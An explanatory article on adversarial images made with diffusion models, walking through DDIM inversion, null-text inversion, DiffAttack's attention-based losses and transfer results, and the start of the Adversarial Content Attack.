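# Adversarial images made by optimizing the inverted latents and initial noise of diffusion models

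## Adversarial images, diffusion models and inversion

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier mislabels it but people still see the same thing in it. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. Since 2023, researchers have used diffusion models to make adversarial images. They run the model backwards to turn a real photograph into noise, change that noise slightly, and run the model forwards again to produce a new picture. With the right change, a photograph of a fire engine becomes a picture that people still see as a fire engine but the classifier labels a tow truck.

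Two 2023 papers set the pattern for these attacks. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which inverts a photograph only partway to noise. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Adversarial Content Attack, which inverts it fully. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogued eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers.

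### How an attacker fools a classifier

A classifier takes in an array of pixel values $x$ and returns a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the true label $y$ gets a low score. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. According to Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack paper, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too faint for people to notice are enough to make a classifier mislabel an image.

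To keep the changes faint, most attackers accept a pixel bound. If $x'$ is the altered image, the usual version is

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le c,$$

which means that no colour value may move by more than $c$. On a scale from 0 to 255, a typical limit is 16. Other bounds in the same family, the $L_p$ norms, limit some total of the changes instead of the largest one. A bound of this sort is easy to state and easy to check, which is a good part of its appeal.

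A bound on how much each pixel can change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Changing the colour of a whole wall by a shade alters thousands of pixels a lot without bothering viewers, but they immediately notice grain in a clear sky even when every pixel stays within the bound. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues show bounded attacks that leave this kind of grain, which they interpret as a sign that the attack has overfitted to one classifier. The Adversarial Content Attack paper argues that the grain doesn't resemble anything in the natural world, so the images differ from the hard cases a classifier really meets, and that defences tuned to bounded noise seem stronger than they are. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) object in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that a real attacker has no reason to obey the bound.

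An unrestricted attack has no bound on pixel changes; the altered image only has to look natural. The Adversarial Content Attack paper defines the task as maximizing the classifier's loss subject to the condition that $x'$ "is natural". Nobody has a formula for "natural", so the 2021 competition used human judges: five annotators voted on whether each altered image still meant the same thing, and five rated its quality. The winning team used ordinary bounded perturbations and raised the bound for each image only until it fooled a separate set of eight classifiers. A small bound was therefore still a decent proxy for naturalness as judged by people, at least compared with the rival methods of 2021.

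Diffusion models offer another way to keep an adversarial image natural. A good image generator mostly produces natural-looking pictures, so an attacker who changes only the generator's input can hope to get a natural picture out. In the Adversarial Content Attack paper, Chen and colleagues describe this using the image manifold, the small subset of possible pixel arrays that natural images are supposed to occupy. They assume that the generator's outputs stay on this manifold, but a large change to the input can break that assumption.

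These attacks need gradients, so the attacker needs access to a classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture and parameters of the target classifier, while in the black-box setting the attacker has neither. Some black-box attackers send the target many queries and estimate the gradient from its outputs. Most diffusion attacks instead make an image that fools a different classifier, called the surrogate model, in the hope that the target will misclassify it too. When it does, the attack is said to transfer.

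The DiffAttack paper includes MI-FGSM, a standard pixel attack that follows the gradient with momentum, in its comparisons. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM cuts that network's accuracy from 92.7% to zero. The accuracy of VGG-19, another convolutional network, falls from 88.7% to 19.9%, but that of ViT-B, a transformer with a quite different architecture, falls only from 93.7% to 67.3%. Most of the interest in diffusion attacks comes from the hope of fooling models like ViT-B more often without adding visible grain.

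### From noise to a picture

DiffAttack and the Adversarial Content Attack both use Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. It is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced to save computation in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). They noticed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people don't perceive, and they used an autoencoder to discard it. Its encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array, the latent $z_0=E(x)$, and its decoder $D$ turns a latent back into an image. In SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 3.1 million numbers, becomes an array of about 65,000. The decoder returns a close but inexact copy, so encoding and decoding a photograph changes it slightly even if nobody has tampered with it.

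The diffusion happens on the latent. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, a latent after $t$ steps of noising is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ is the signal level. (Many later papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the same quantity.) The signal level starts at 1 and falls nearly to 0 at the last step, $T$, where the latent is practically all noise. Generation starts from there, hence the name initial noise for $z_T$.

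A network, usually of the U-shaped type known as a U-Net, learns to undo the noising. It receives the noisy latent, the step number and an encoding $C$ of a text prompt, and it returns a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)$ of the noise in the latent. Training minimizes the average of $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)\|_2^2$ over many images, noises and steps. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean latent, because one can solve the noising formula for $z_0$:

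$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

That one-shot guess is blurry when $t$ is large, so samplers move gradually. The sampler of Song, Meng and Ermon, known as DDIM, takes the guess and puts back a slightly smaller dose of the same predicted noise:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C).$$

The standard sampler before DDIM added fresh random noise at each step, so one starting point could lead to many different pictures. DDIM adds none, so the initial noise determines the picture once the prompt and settings are fixed. Song and colleagues found that 20 to 100 steps gave images about as good as 1,000 did, and that images from the same initial noise shared most of their high-level features whether the sampler took 20 steps or 1,000. Because the initial noise largely determines these features,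 it is an attractive target for adversarial optimization.

The prompt acts on the picture through attention layers inside the network. Rombach and colleagues use the standard formula

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

In a cross-attention layer, $Q$ comes from the regions of the image, while $K$ and $V$ come from the words of the prompt. The softmax term is a table of weights with a row for every region and a column for every word. Each word's column, arranged as an image, is its cross-attention map, and the map for "dog" tends to have high weights where the dog is. In a self-attention layer, all three matrices come from the image regions, so the weights relate regions to one another and reflect the image's layout. Denoising already computes both kinds of map, and an attacker can include them in the objective, as DiffAttack does.

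Samplers usually strengthen the effect of the text with a trick called classifier-free guidance. At every step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction past the other:

$$\tilde\epsilon=w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

Here $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$, only the prompted prediction contributes. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5, which weights the prompted prediction by 7.5 and the empty-prompt prediction by $-6.5$.

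### Running the sampler backwards

To attack a real photograph this way, one needs the noise from which the model would regenerate it. Finding that noise is inversion. Since the DDIM step contains no randomness, it ought to be possible to solve it for the noisier latent, and the algebra is short:

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\left(\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon^*}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon^*.$$

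This is the same as the denoising rule, except that it steps to a noisier level. The inverse is exact only if $\epsilon^*$ is the noise that the network will predict at $z_{t+1}$ when the sampler denoises it, but $z_{t+1}$ is what we are trying to compute.

DDIM inversion avoids this circularity by using the noise predicted at the current latent, $z_t$, in place of the noise predicted at the next one. Song and colleagues justify this by comparing DDIM to Euler's method for solving a differential equation. If the steps are small enough, neighbouring latents are nearly the same, and so are the predictions. Inversion starts at the encoded photograph, $z_0$, and repeats the step. The number of steps taken is the inversion depth, and a full inversion runs to $z_T$.

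A one-number example shows the size of the error. Suppose the latent is 1.0, the signal level is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and the network predicts noise of 0.5. The estimate of the clean value is $(1.0-\sqrt{0.1}\times0.5)/\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.887$. Adding noise up to the new level gives $\sqrt{0.8}\times0.887+\sqrt{0.2}\times0.5\approx1.017$. Denoising from 1.017 back to the old level returns exactly 1.0 if the network predicts 0.5 again. If it predicts 0.52 instead, the clean estimate is about 0.877 and the step returns about 0.997, an error of about 0.003.

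The loss of 0.003 is the mismatch between the two predictions, 0.02, multiplied by about 0.158, a factor that depends only on the two signal levels. *FreeInv* (2025) analyzes the error in the same way. The noise schedule is fixed in advance, so the size of the error depends on the mismatch. The errors accumulate from step to step.

Images are reconstructed more accurately when inversion and regeneration use more steps. Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated each image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured the mean squared error per value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0065 with 20, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. An attacker who has to regenerate the image at every round of an optimization will want to use few steps to limit computation, which makes the error larger.

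Inversion can reconstruct an image well without recovering the noise that generated it. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) generated images from known noise, inverted them and compared the result with the original noise. The earlier methods they tested reconstructed the images reasonably well but consistently failed to recover the noise. The approximation error was largest in the first inversion steps, close to the clean image, and remained large there even with 1,000 steps.

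Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) found in *There and Back Again* that in smooth areas such as sky or a plain wall, most of the error builds up within the first tenth of the inversion, and the resulting latent varies less there than real noise would. They also measured correlations between values in small patches of the latent, which should be close to zero in pure noise. For SDXL, the strongest correlations averaged 0.036 in fresh noise and 0.155 in inverted latents. An inverted latent thus retains a faint trace of the photograph, and they also found that edits in the smooth areas came out weaker. I expect some of this to carry over to attacks, since they start from the same latents, but neither study tested one.

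The most common of several repairs treats the circular equation as a fixed-point problem. It starts with a guess for $z_{t+1}$, uses the network to predict the noise at that guess, recomputes $z_{t+1}$, and repeats until the value settles. Zeng and colleagues use this method for most of the inversion but find the first step by gradient descent. Staniszewski and colleagues instead replace the first few steps with the plain noising formula, which reduces the correlations without making the reconstruction worse.

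### Guidance and null-text inversion

Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) found in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* that the error accumulated during inversion is negligible when a model runs without a prompt, but that a large guidance scale amplifies it into visible artefacts.

The formula for $\tilde\epsilon$ explains why. Suppose that in the example above the prompted prediction is off by 0.02 and the empty-prompt prediction is exactly right. At $w=7.5$ the guided prediction is off by 0.15, and the value comes back as 0.976 instead of 0.997. If both predictions were off by the same 0.02, the guided prediction would also be off by only 0.02, because the weights 7.5 and −6.5 sum to 1. Guidance therefore magnifies only the part of the error that the two predictions do not share. According to *EDICT* (2022), a paper on exact inversion, the difference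 between the two predictions is inconsistent from one step to the next, so the errors can't be relied on to cancel.

Mokady and colleagues invert with guidance switched off, at $w=1$. But an editor wants strong guidance during denoising, which creates another mismatch. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 with the prompt and 0.48 without it. Inversion at $w=1$ uses 0.50, while denoising at $w=7.5$ uses $7.5\times0.50-6.5\times0.48=0.63$. The example's 1.0 then comes back as 0.979, even though the network's predictions have not changed.

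Null-text inversion removes the mismatch by adjusting the empty prompt. To the network, the empty prompt is just an array of numbers, its embedding, and nothing forces anyone to keep those numbers. Mokady and colleagues first invert at $w=1$ and store the whole chain of latents $z_0^*,\dots,z_T^*$. Then they denoise from $z_T^*$ at $w=7.5$, and at each step they tune that step's embedding $\varnothing_t$ by gradient descent to minimize

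$$\big\|z_{t-1}^*-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,C)\big\|_2^2,$$

the distance between the stored latent and the one the sampler actually reaches from its current position $\bar z_t$. The next step continues from the point reached, so it can make up for whatever error remains. The model's weights and the real prompt stay as they were.

In the one-number example, where the prompted prediction at the noisier latent is 0.52, the optimizer has to move the empty-prompt prediction to about 0.523. The guided prediction is then 0.5, and the step lands on 1.0 again. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) avoids the optimization by replacing the empty prompt's embedding with the real prompt's. The two predictions become identical, so guidance has no effect. In the example, however, the prediction stays at 0.52, which leaves the original error of 0.003 that the full method can remove.

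Mokady and colleagues tested their method on 100 captioned photographs. Reconstructions were good after 250 optimization iterations, which took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor. After 500 iterations, they were close to the autoencoder's own reconstructions, the best any method can achieve without changing the autoencoder. The caption had little effect on reconstruction, and even captions taken at random from other photographs worked. This helps attackers, who tend to use an automatic caption or just the category name.

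Both 2023 attacks adopted null-text inversion. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) still gives the problem it addresses, amplification by guidance, as the reason for adapting the technique. Its limitation for an attacker is that the tuned embeddings fit the path from the unaltered noise back to the photograph. Once the attacker changes the noise, the sampler follows a different path, and the embeddings do not ensure that it ends near the photograph.

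### Test images and measures

Both 2023 papers test on the ImageNet-compatible dataset, which has 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels with the same labels as ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers. The Adversarial Content Attack paper says the images come from ImageNet's validation set, while the DiffAttack paper says they come from the development set of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The DiffAttack paper shrinks the images to 224 by 224 pixels for its tests.

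The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies. Some papers, including DiffAttack's, instead report the remaining accuracy, which is the share that the target still classifies correctly. The two add up to 100%, but the success rate also includes mistakes that the classifier would make without an attack. Mixer-L, one of DiffAttack's targets, correctly classifies only 76.5% of the clean test images, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 23.5%. The organizers of the 2021 competition avoided this problem by choosing images that their target models already classified correctly.

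The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are by passing both through a trained network and comparing the statistics of the resulting features. A lower value means the sets are more alike. The DiffAttack paper compares its 1,000 images with ImageNet's validation set. The unmodified images score 57.8, so that figure, rather than zero, is the baseline for an attack that does no visible harm. MI-FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, scores 81.2.

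LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares each altered image with its original. It adds up the differences between the two images' features at several layers of a network, and again a lower score means the images are closer. If an attack replaced every fire engine with a different but equally convincing one, FID might barely change, but LPIPS would rise.

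## DiffAttack: changing a partly inverted latent under attention constraints

DiffAttack stops the inversion after a quarter of the sampler's steps and changes the resulting latent, using the diffusion network's attention maps to preserve the image's layout. Chen and colleagues treat the attack as a special kind of image editing.

### Why stop partway

Chen and colleagues invert the image only partway because, as earlier work on image editing observed, a sampler sets the broad arrangement of a picture in its early, noisy steps and fills in detail in the later ones. If an attacker changes a fully noised latent, the change passes through every step, including those that set the arrangement, so objects can move or lose their shape. After a shallow inversion, the latent still contains the arrangement, and the few remaining steps mostly alter detail. But if the inversion is too shallow, the original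 image dominates the latent and the attack can change very little.

Five inverted steps cover a quarter of a 20-step schedule but half of a 10-step one. When Chen and colleagues tried five inverted steps with a 10-step sampler, the structure of the images changed completely, and they left the result out of their comparison. They settled on 20 steps because a longer schedule would again restrict the attack.

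They also expect denoising to make the changes less specific to one surrogate model, because the five remaining steps tend to remove fine grain and leave broader patterns that follow the content of the image.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the diffusion model can itself recognize images, so the attack should try to fool it too. Stable Diffusion was trained on many captioned images, and other researchers have used such models to classify pictures and to outline the objects in them. Attackers already knew that an image made to fool two classifiers at once is more likely to fool a third. If the diffusion network can serve as the second classifier, attacking it should improve transfer with little extra computation, since the attack has to run the network anyway. They call this an implicit ensemble.

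### From photograph to adversarial image

The attack first encodes the 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a latent with 28 by 28 positions and four values at each. That makes 3,136 values, compared with 150,528 colour values in the image. The prompt is just the name of the correct category, such as "fire engine", though an attacker without the label could use the surrogate's prediction. The public code, *DiffAttack* (2023), runs on Stable Diffusion 2.0.

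Inversion uses a guidance scale of 0, which leaves only the empty-prompt prediction, while denoising uses 2.5. Null-text inversion then corrects the mismatch over the five steps. In the main program, *diff_latent_attack.py*, the optimizer runs 10 iterations on the embedding for the noisiest step and increases the count by two at each later step, for a total of 70.

The attack then freezes the embeddings and optimizes the latent $z_t$. The altered image is

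$$x'=D\big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Denoise}\circ\cdots\circ\mathrm{Denoise}}_{5}(z_t)\big),$$

where $D$ is the decoder. At each iteration the program takes two latents through the same five denoising steps, the altered one and an untouched copy. The decoder turns the altered latent into an image and the surrogate model scores it. The gradient then flows back through the surrogate, the decoder and all five steps to the latent. The untouched copy only supplies attention maps for comparison.

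Chen and colleagues run 30 of these iterations at a learning rate of 0.01 with AdamW, a gradient method that rescales each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. The procedure sets no limit on how much a pixel can change. In one of their examples, the largest change to a colour value is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pixel attacks shown for comparison stay within 0.063. The optimizer's settings do limit changes to the latent, because AdamW typically moves a number by no more than about the learning rate at each iteration. Over 30 iterations, a number can therefore shift by roughly 0.3, and the values in a noised latent have a spread of around 1.

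### The three losses

The quantity that AdamW minimizes is

$$L=10\,L_{\text{attack}}+10{,}000\,L_{\text{transfer}}+100\,L_{\text{structure}}.$$

The attack loss is the negative of the surrogate's cross-entropy $J$, which equals the logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the surrogate gives to the true label:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-J(x',y)=\log p_y(x').$$

Its gradient lowers the true label's score and raises each other label's score in proportion to that other label's current probability. The image therefore drifts towards the wrong label to which the surrogate already assigns the highest probability. For a fire engine, that is more likely to be a tow truck than a teapot. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss keeps pushing the true label's probability down after the prediction has changed, until the 30 iterations end. But when $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes.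 To avoid this for bird and car photographs, *diff_latent_attack.py* divides the surrogate's scores by 10.

The transfer loss applies to the diffusion network. Let $\bar A$ be the cross-attention map for the category name, averaged over the denoising steps. The loss is its variance across the image:

$$L_{\text{transfer}}=\mathrm{Var}(\bar A).$$

The program's map is a grid of 7 by 7 regions, but suppose it had only four, with weights of 0.09 on the fire engine and 0.01 on each of three patches of background. The mean is 0.03 and the variance is 0.0012, which the factor of 10,000 turns into 12. Without such a large factor, the loss would be too small to matter. The gradient pushes each weight towards the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean, so it lowers the weight on the fire engine three times as hard as it raises the weight on any one patch. The picture changes until the network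 links the words "fire engine" about equally to every region. A flat map has zero variance even if all its weights are high, so the loss removes the object's location from the map without necessarily weakening the object's link to the word.

The structure loss compares the self-attention maps $S$ of the altered latent with the maps $S^{\text{fix}}$ of the untouched copy:

$$L_{\text{structure}}=\|S-S^{\text{fix}}\|_2^2.$$

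The program *attentionControl.py* sums the mean squared difference over layers and steps. At the first iteration the two latents are identical, so this loss and its gradient are zero. As the attack changes the image, the gradient grows and pulls the image back towards the original relations between regions. For instance, two patches of a fire engine's side should still resemble each other, and the road should not begin to resemble the ladder. The reference is the reconstruction, so the loss cannot correct errors from the inversion.

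*Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some independent support for using the maps in this way. Liu and colleagues generated pictures from prompts that named one of ten animals or one of ten colours, and trained a small classifier to identify the animal or colour from the attention maps alone. With self-attention maps, the classifier identified five of the animals with average accuracies of 36% to 59%, where guessing would give 10%, but it mostly failed on colours, with accuracies of 0% to 19%. When they edited an image while copying the original's self-attention maps into every layer, the result kept so much of the original structure that the edit failed. Copying the maps into only the middle layers preserved the structure and still allowed the edit to work.

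Self-attention is therefore a sensible record of layout and shape. It records little about colour, so the structure loss probably leaves an attack fairly free to change colours. The failed edits also suggest that a strict enough constraint would block the attack as well, so the weight on this loss has to stay moderate.

The evidence for the transfer loss is less direct. The classifier of Liu and colleagues identified the five animals from cross-attention maps with accuracies of 93% to 98%. But each map came from the attention between an image and the name of its animal, so the classifier could have relied on the name, whereas DiffAttack depends on the network recognizing the object in the picture. Chen and colleagues give a more relevant example, in which the prompt mentions both bananas and a pineapple and the map for each word highlights the correct fruit.

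### Transfer to other classifiers

Chen and colleagues used nine of 11 classifiers as surrogate models. With each surrogate, they made adversarial versions of the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and tested them on the other ten classifiers. The 11 classifiers are five convolutional networks, four transformers and two Mixers, and their average accuracy on the unaltered images is 89.4%.

The table gives the average accuracy after the attack, in percent, so a lower number means better transfer. The two attacks used for comparison are the strongest pixel attacks in the journal version of the paper. S²I-FGSM averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image, and PI-FGSM spreads each change over a patch of neighbouring pixels.

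| Surrogate model | DiffAttack | S²I-FGSM | PI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 38.2 | 49.0 | 52.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 50.5 |
| Swin-B | 38.8 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Mixer-B | 46.8 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| ViT-B | 32.2 | 32.4 | 33.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2 | 20.5 | 31.4 |
| DeiT-B | 31.2 | 25.7 | 34.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 58.4 |

DiffAttack transfers best from six of the nine surrogate models. It leads by about 10 points when the surrogate is VGG-19 or MobileNet-v2, but by less than two for the other four, and the ViT-B result is practically a tie. S²I-FGSM transfers better from ConvNeXt and DeiT-B, and PI-FGSM transfers better from Inception-v3. The preprint by Chen and colleagues also tested the older MI-FGSM, which the journal table omits. MI-FGSM also beats DiffAttack from Inception-v3, with 60.6%.

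Which attack is stronger depends on the kind of target model, which the averages don't show. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM cuts the accuracy of the convolutional VGG-19 to 9.2%, compared with 24.4% for DiffAttack, but DiffAttack is stronger on the transformer ViT-B (48.8% against 63.9%). With the transformer DeiT-B as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM is again far stronger on a closely related model, the smaller DeiT-S (3.9% against 18.2%), while DiffAttack is stronger on the convolutional ConvNeXt (37.5% against 50.4%). So DiffAttack's advantage is mainly in transferring from one architecture to another, as one would expect if its broad patterns depend less on the surrogate. A different mix of target models could therefore change which attack is stronger on average.

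DiffAttack is less reliable on the surrogate model itself than the pixel attacks, which reduce the surrogate's accuracy to almost zero in nearly every case. DiffAttack leaves the accuracy between 1.8% and 16.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the same preference for large patterns, which makes it hard to fit one classifier perfectly.

Its images are also closer to ordinary photographs, with an FID of 62.3 to 73.3 over the nine surrogates, against the baseline of 57.8. S²I-FGSM ranges from 66.4 to 99.4 and PI-FGSM from 85.5 to 101.8. LPIPS differs much less, ranging from 0.126 to 0.154 for DiffAttack and from 0.134 to 0.177 for S²I-FGSM. DiffAttack therefore moves each image almost as far from its original as S²I-FGSM does by this measure, and most of the visual gain comes from the kind of change it makes.

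Like DiffAttack, attacks based on generative adversarial networks (GANs) use an image generator. The attacker trains the generator once, and it then produces a perturbation for any image in a single pass. DiffAttack optimizes each image separately, which is much slower. In the tests that Chen and colleagues ran with VGG-19, DiffAttack left an average accuracy of 38.2%, with an FID of 63.9, while the best GAN attack left 50.2%, with an FID of 246.7.

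### Birds, cars and satellite images

Results on other datasets depend heavily on the surrogate. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 bird photographs from CUB-200-2011 and 1,000 car photographs from Stanford Cars. They used one of three convolutional networks as the surrogate to make adversarial images, then tested the images on the other two. The table again gives the average remaining accuracy, in percent.

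| Surrogate model | Birds: DiffAttack | Birds: best rival | Cars: DiffAttack | Cars: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 18.3 (NCF) | 14.1 | 25.1 (S²I-FGSM) |
| SENet154 | 52.6 | 15.5 (NCF) | 34.9 | 24.1 (PI-FGSM) |
| SE-ResNet101 | 25.3 | 14.8 (NCF) | 16.8 | 18.8 (S²I-FGSM) |

NCF is an unrestricted attack that recolours the image. Chen and colleagues point out that many bird species differ in colour, so NCF may turn a picture of one species into a picture of another, and the classifier's new answer would then not be a mistake. If NCF were excluded, DiffAttack would rank first on birds when the adversarial images are crafted on ResNet-50 or SE-ResNet101. When they are crafted on SENet154, it would still do worse than nearly every rival, even though it cuts SENet154's own accuracy to 2.5%.

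The objection to NCF could apply to DiffAttack too, because self-attention maps hold little information about colour. The problem is probably smaller, since DiffAttack changes the birds less, with an LPIPS between 0.104 and 0.122 compared with around 0.3 for NCF. Someone who knows birds would have to look at the pictures to be sure.

As a harder test, Chen and colleagues used 200 aerial photographs from UC Merced, a land-use classification dataset, which are less like Stable Diffusion's training images than cars, birds and ImageNet categories are. With the transformer Swin-B as the surrogate, DiffAttack cut the other models' average accuracy to 47.7%, compared with 81.0% for S²I-FGSM. With ViT-B, both attacks were weak, at 86.7% and 87.8%. DiffAttack also had trouble fooling its own surrogates. ResNet-50 correctly classified 44.5% of the images made to fool it, compared with 0.5% for S²I-FGSM.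 A diffusion model trained on few aerial photographs may be poor at altering them precisely, although 200 images is a small sample.

All of these attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, and DiffAttack hardly transfers in that setting. With the transfer loss removed and VGG-19 as the surrogate, it produced the chosen label in 61.4% of cases on VGG-19 and in 0.1% on the other models, where its rivals did no better than 0.6%. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 increased success to 99.8% on VGG-19 and 3.7% on the other models, but FID rose from 74.7 to 147.2. The small learning rate evidently helps a lot to keep the images natural.

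### What each component contributes

Chen and colleagues tested the effects of prompt guidance and the cross-attention transfer loss, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With neither, the other models averaged 70.0% accuracy. Adding prompt guidance lowered this to 66.5%, and adding the transfer loss as well lowered it to 65.4%.

Most of the gain therefore comes from the prompt, which they think directs the attack towards the object. The loss designed to fool the diffusion model adds 1.1 points. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a single model's accuracy is about 1.5 points. Averaging over ten models and reusing the same images makes the comparison more precise than that, but the effect is small and uneven. Adding the loss lowers VGG-19's accuracy by 3.6 points but slightly raises the accuracy of ViT-B, Mixer-B and four classifiers with extra training against attacks.

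In another experiment, Chen and colleagues dropped the cross-attention loss and attacked two surrogate classifiers at once. Average accuracy on the remaining models was 4 to 14 points lower than with ordinary DiffAttack on one of the two, depending on the pair. Adding ResNet-50 to VGG-19, for example, lowered it from 40.1% to 27.1%. These surrogates differ from the one in the first experiment, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the diffusion model looks like a weak substitute for a second classifier. Chen and colleagues concede part of this. Stable Diffusion makes no classification decision, so the loss can only disturb its attention maps, whereas an attack on a real classifier targets its prediction directly.

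The measures for keeping the image intact have clearer effects. Inception-v3 was again the surrogate.

| Inverted steps (of 20) | Self-attention loss | Null-text inversion | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | no | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 | no | no | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 | yes | no | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 62.3 | 0.126 |

Halving the inversion depth accounts for most of the improvement. At five steps, the self-attention loss lowers FID by 3.2 points, about a third of the remaining excess over the baseline. In the example images, Chen and colleagues find that the shallower inversion mainly preserves structure and the self-attention loss improves texture.

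These controls also weaken the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing them lowers the average accuracy of the other models from 38.2% to 25.5% but raises FID from 63.9 to 96.2. More iterations or a higher guidance scale also strengthen the attack but degrade the image. A guidance scale of 2.5 is a good compromise, because going from 1.0 to 2.5 improves transfer a lot and barely changes FID or LPIPS. Five inverted steps still distort some photographs badly, and the instructions in *DiffAttack* recommend a shallower inversion or a mask for these.

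### Changes that made transfer worse

Chen and colleagues chose to alter the latent because doing so fooled more models. Altering the text embedding, the usual method in image editing, fooled Inception-v3 equally well, but it left the other models at 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.4% when the latent was altered.

The mask, one of two further ideas that they tried with little success, restricts the attack to the object. They averaged the cross-attention map for the category name, enlarged it to the size of the image and used it to decide where the altered picture would replace the original. This made the changes harder to notice, with LPIPS falling from 0.126 to about 0.064, but the other models' average accuracy rose from 65.4% to between 73.3% and 76.5%, depending on the type of mask. They attribute the weaker attack to classifiers' use of the background, which the masked attack leaves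 alone. The masked images also contain much less change overall, which could weaken the attack whichever part of the picture the mask protected. Comparing the mask with a weaker attack on the whole image, at the same LPIPS, would help to tell these explanations apart.

The other idea was to steer the image towards likely mistakes. The prompt listed the surrogate's five most probable labels instead of only the category name. Additional loss terms pushed the surrogate's prediction towards one of the four runners-up and shifted the diffusion network's attention from the first label to the others. This made the attack more effective on Inception-v3, whose accuracy fell from 13.9% to 5.9%. But the attack was less effective on the other models, whose average accuracy was 69.1% instead of 65.4%. A version with only two labels did even worse, at 70.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra terms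 narrow the search too much. The runners-up are also one surrogate's predictions, and other classifiers may not make the same ones.

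## Adversarial Content Attack: changing the fully inverted initial noise

The Adversarial Content Attack inverts a photograph through all 50 steps of the sampler and then changes the initial noise. DiffAttack avoids the noisiest steps because a change made there can move or distort objects. In the Adversarial Content Attack paper, Chen and colleagues treat some of this freedom to change objects as an advantage, because they expect an attack that can alter shape, texture and colour together to fool more classifiers.

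### The manifold argument

Earlier unrestricted attacks mostly alter one kind of content, by bending the image slightly, changing its texture or recolouring it. Chen and colleagues object that the recolouring attacks, the most natural-looking of these, need extra restrictions to look realistic. ColorFool, for example, relies on human intuition about which parts of a picture people look at closely. Natural Color Fool (NCF in the bird tests) takes its colours from a particular collection of labelled scenes, which limits what it can do. Chen and colleagues want an attack that finds its own mix of changes for each image.

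Adversarial Content Attack makes adversarial images with an image generator. A generator trained on millions of photographs turns points in its input space into natural-looking pictures, and the attack treats this space as a map of the image manifold. Once the attacker has found the point that corresponds to a photograph, moving it a little should give another natural picture, and the attacker can choose the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The change isn't limited to colour or texture, so a fire engine might get a duller red, a slightly different grille and a different wall behind it in one step. The attack uses Stable Diffusion because its pictures are realistic and its latent space is thought to align well with the content of images.

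Chen and colleagues also expect changes along the manifold to affect classifiers strongly, because classifiers learn from natural images and so fit the same manifold. The opposite is equally plausible, since a classifier should be most reliable on the kind of image it was trained on and least reliable on unusual grain that no training image contains. The manifold argument doesn't settle which effect is larger, so the evidence that the attacks transfer has to come from experiments.

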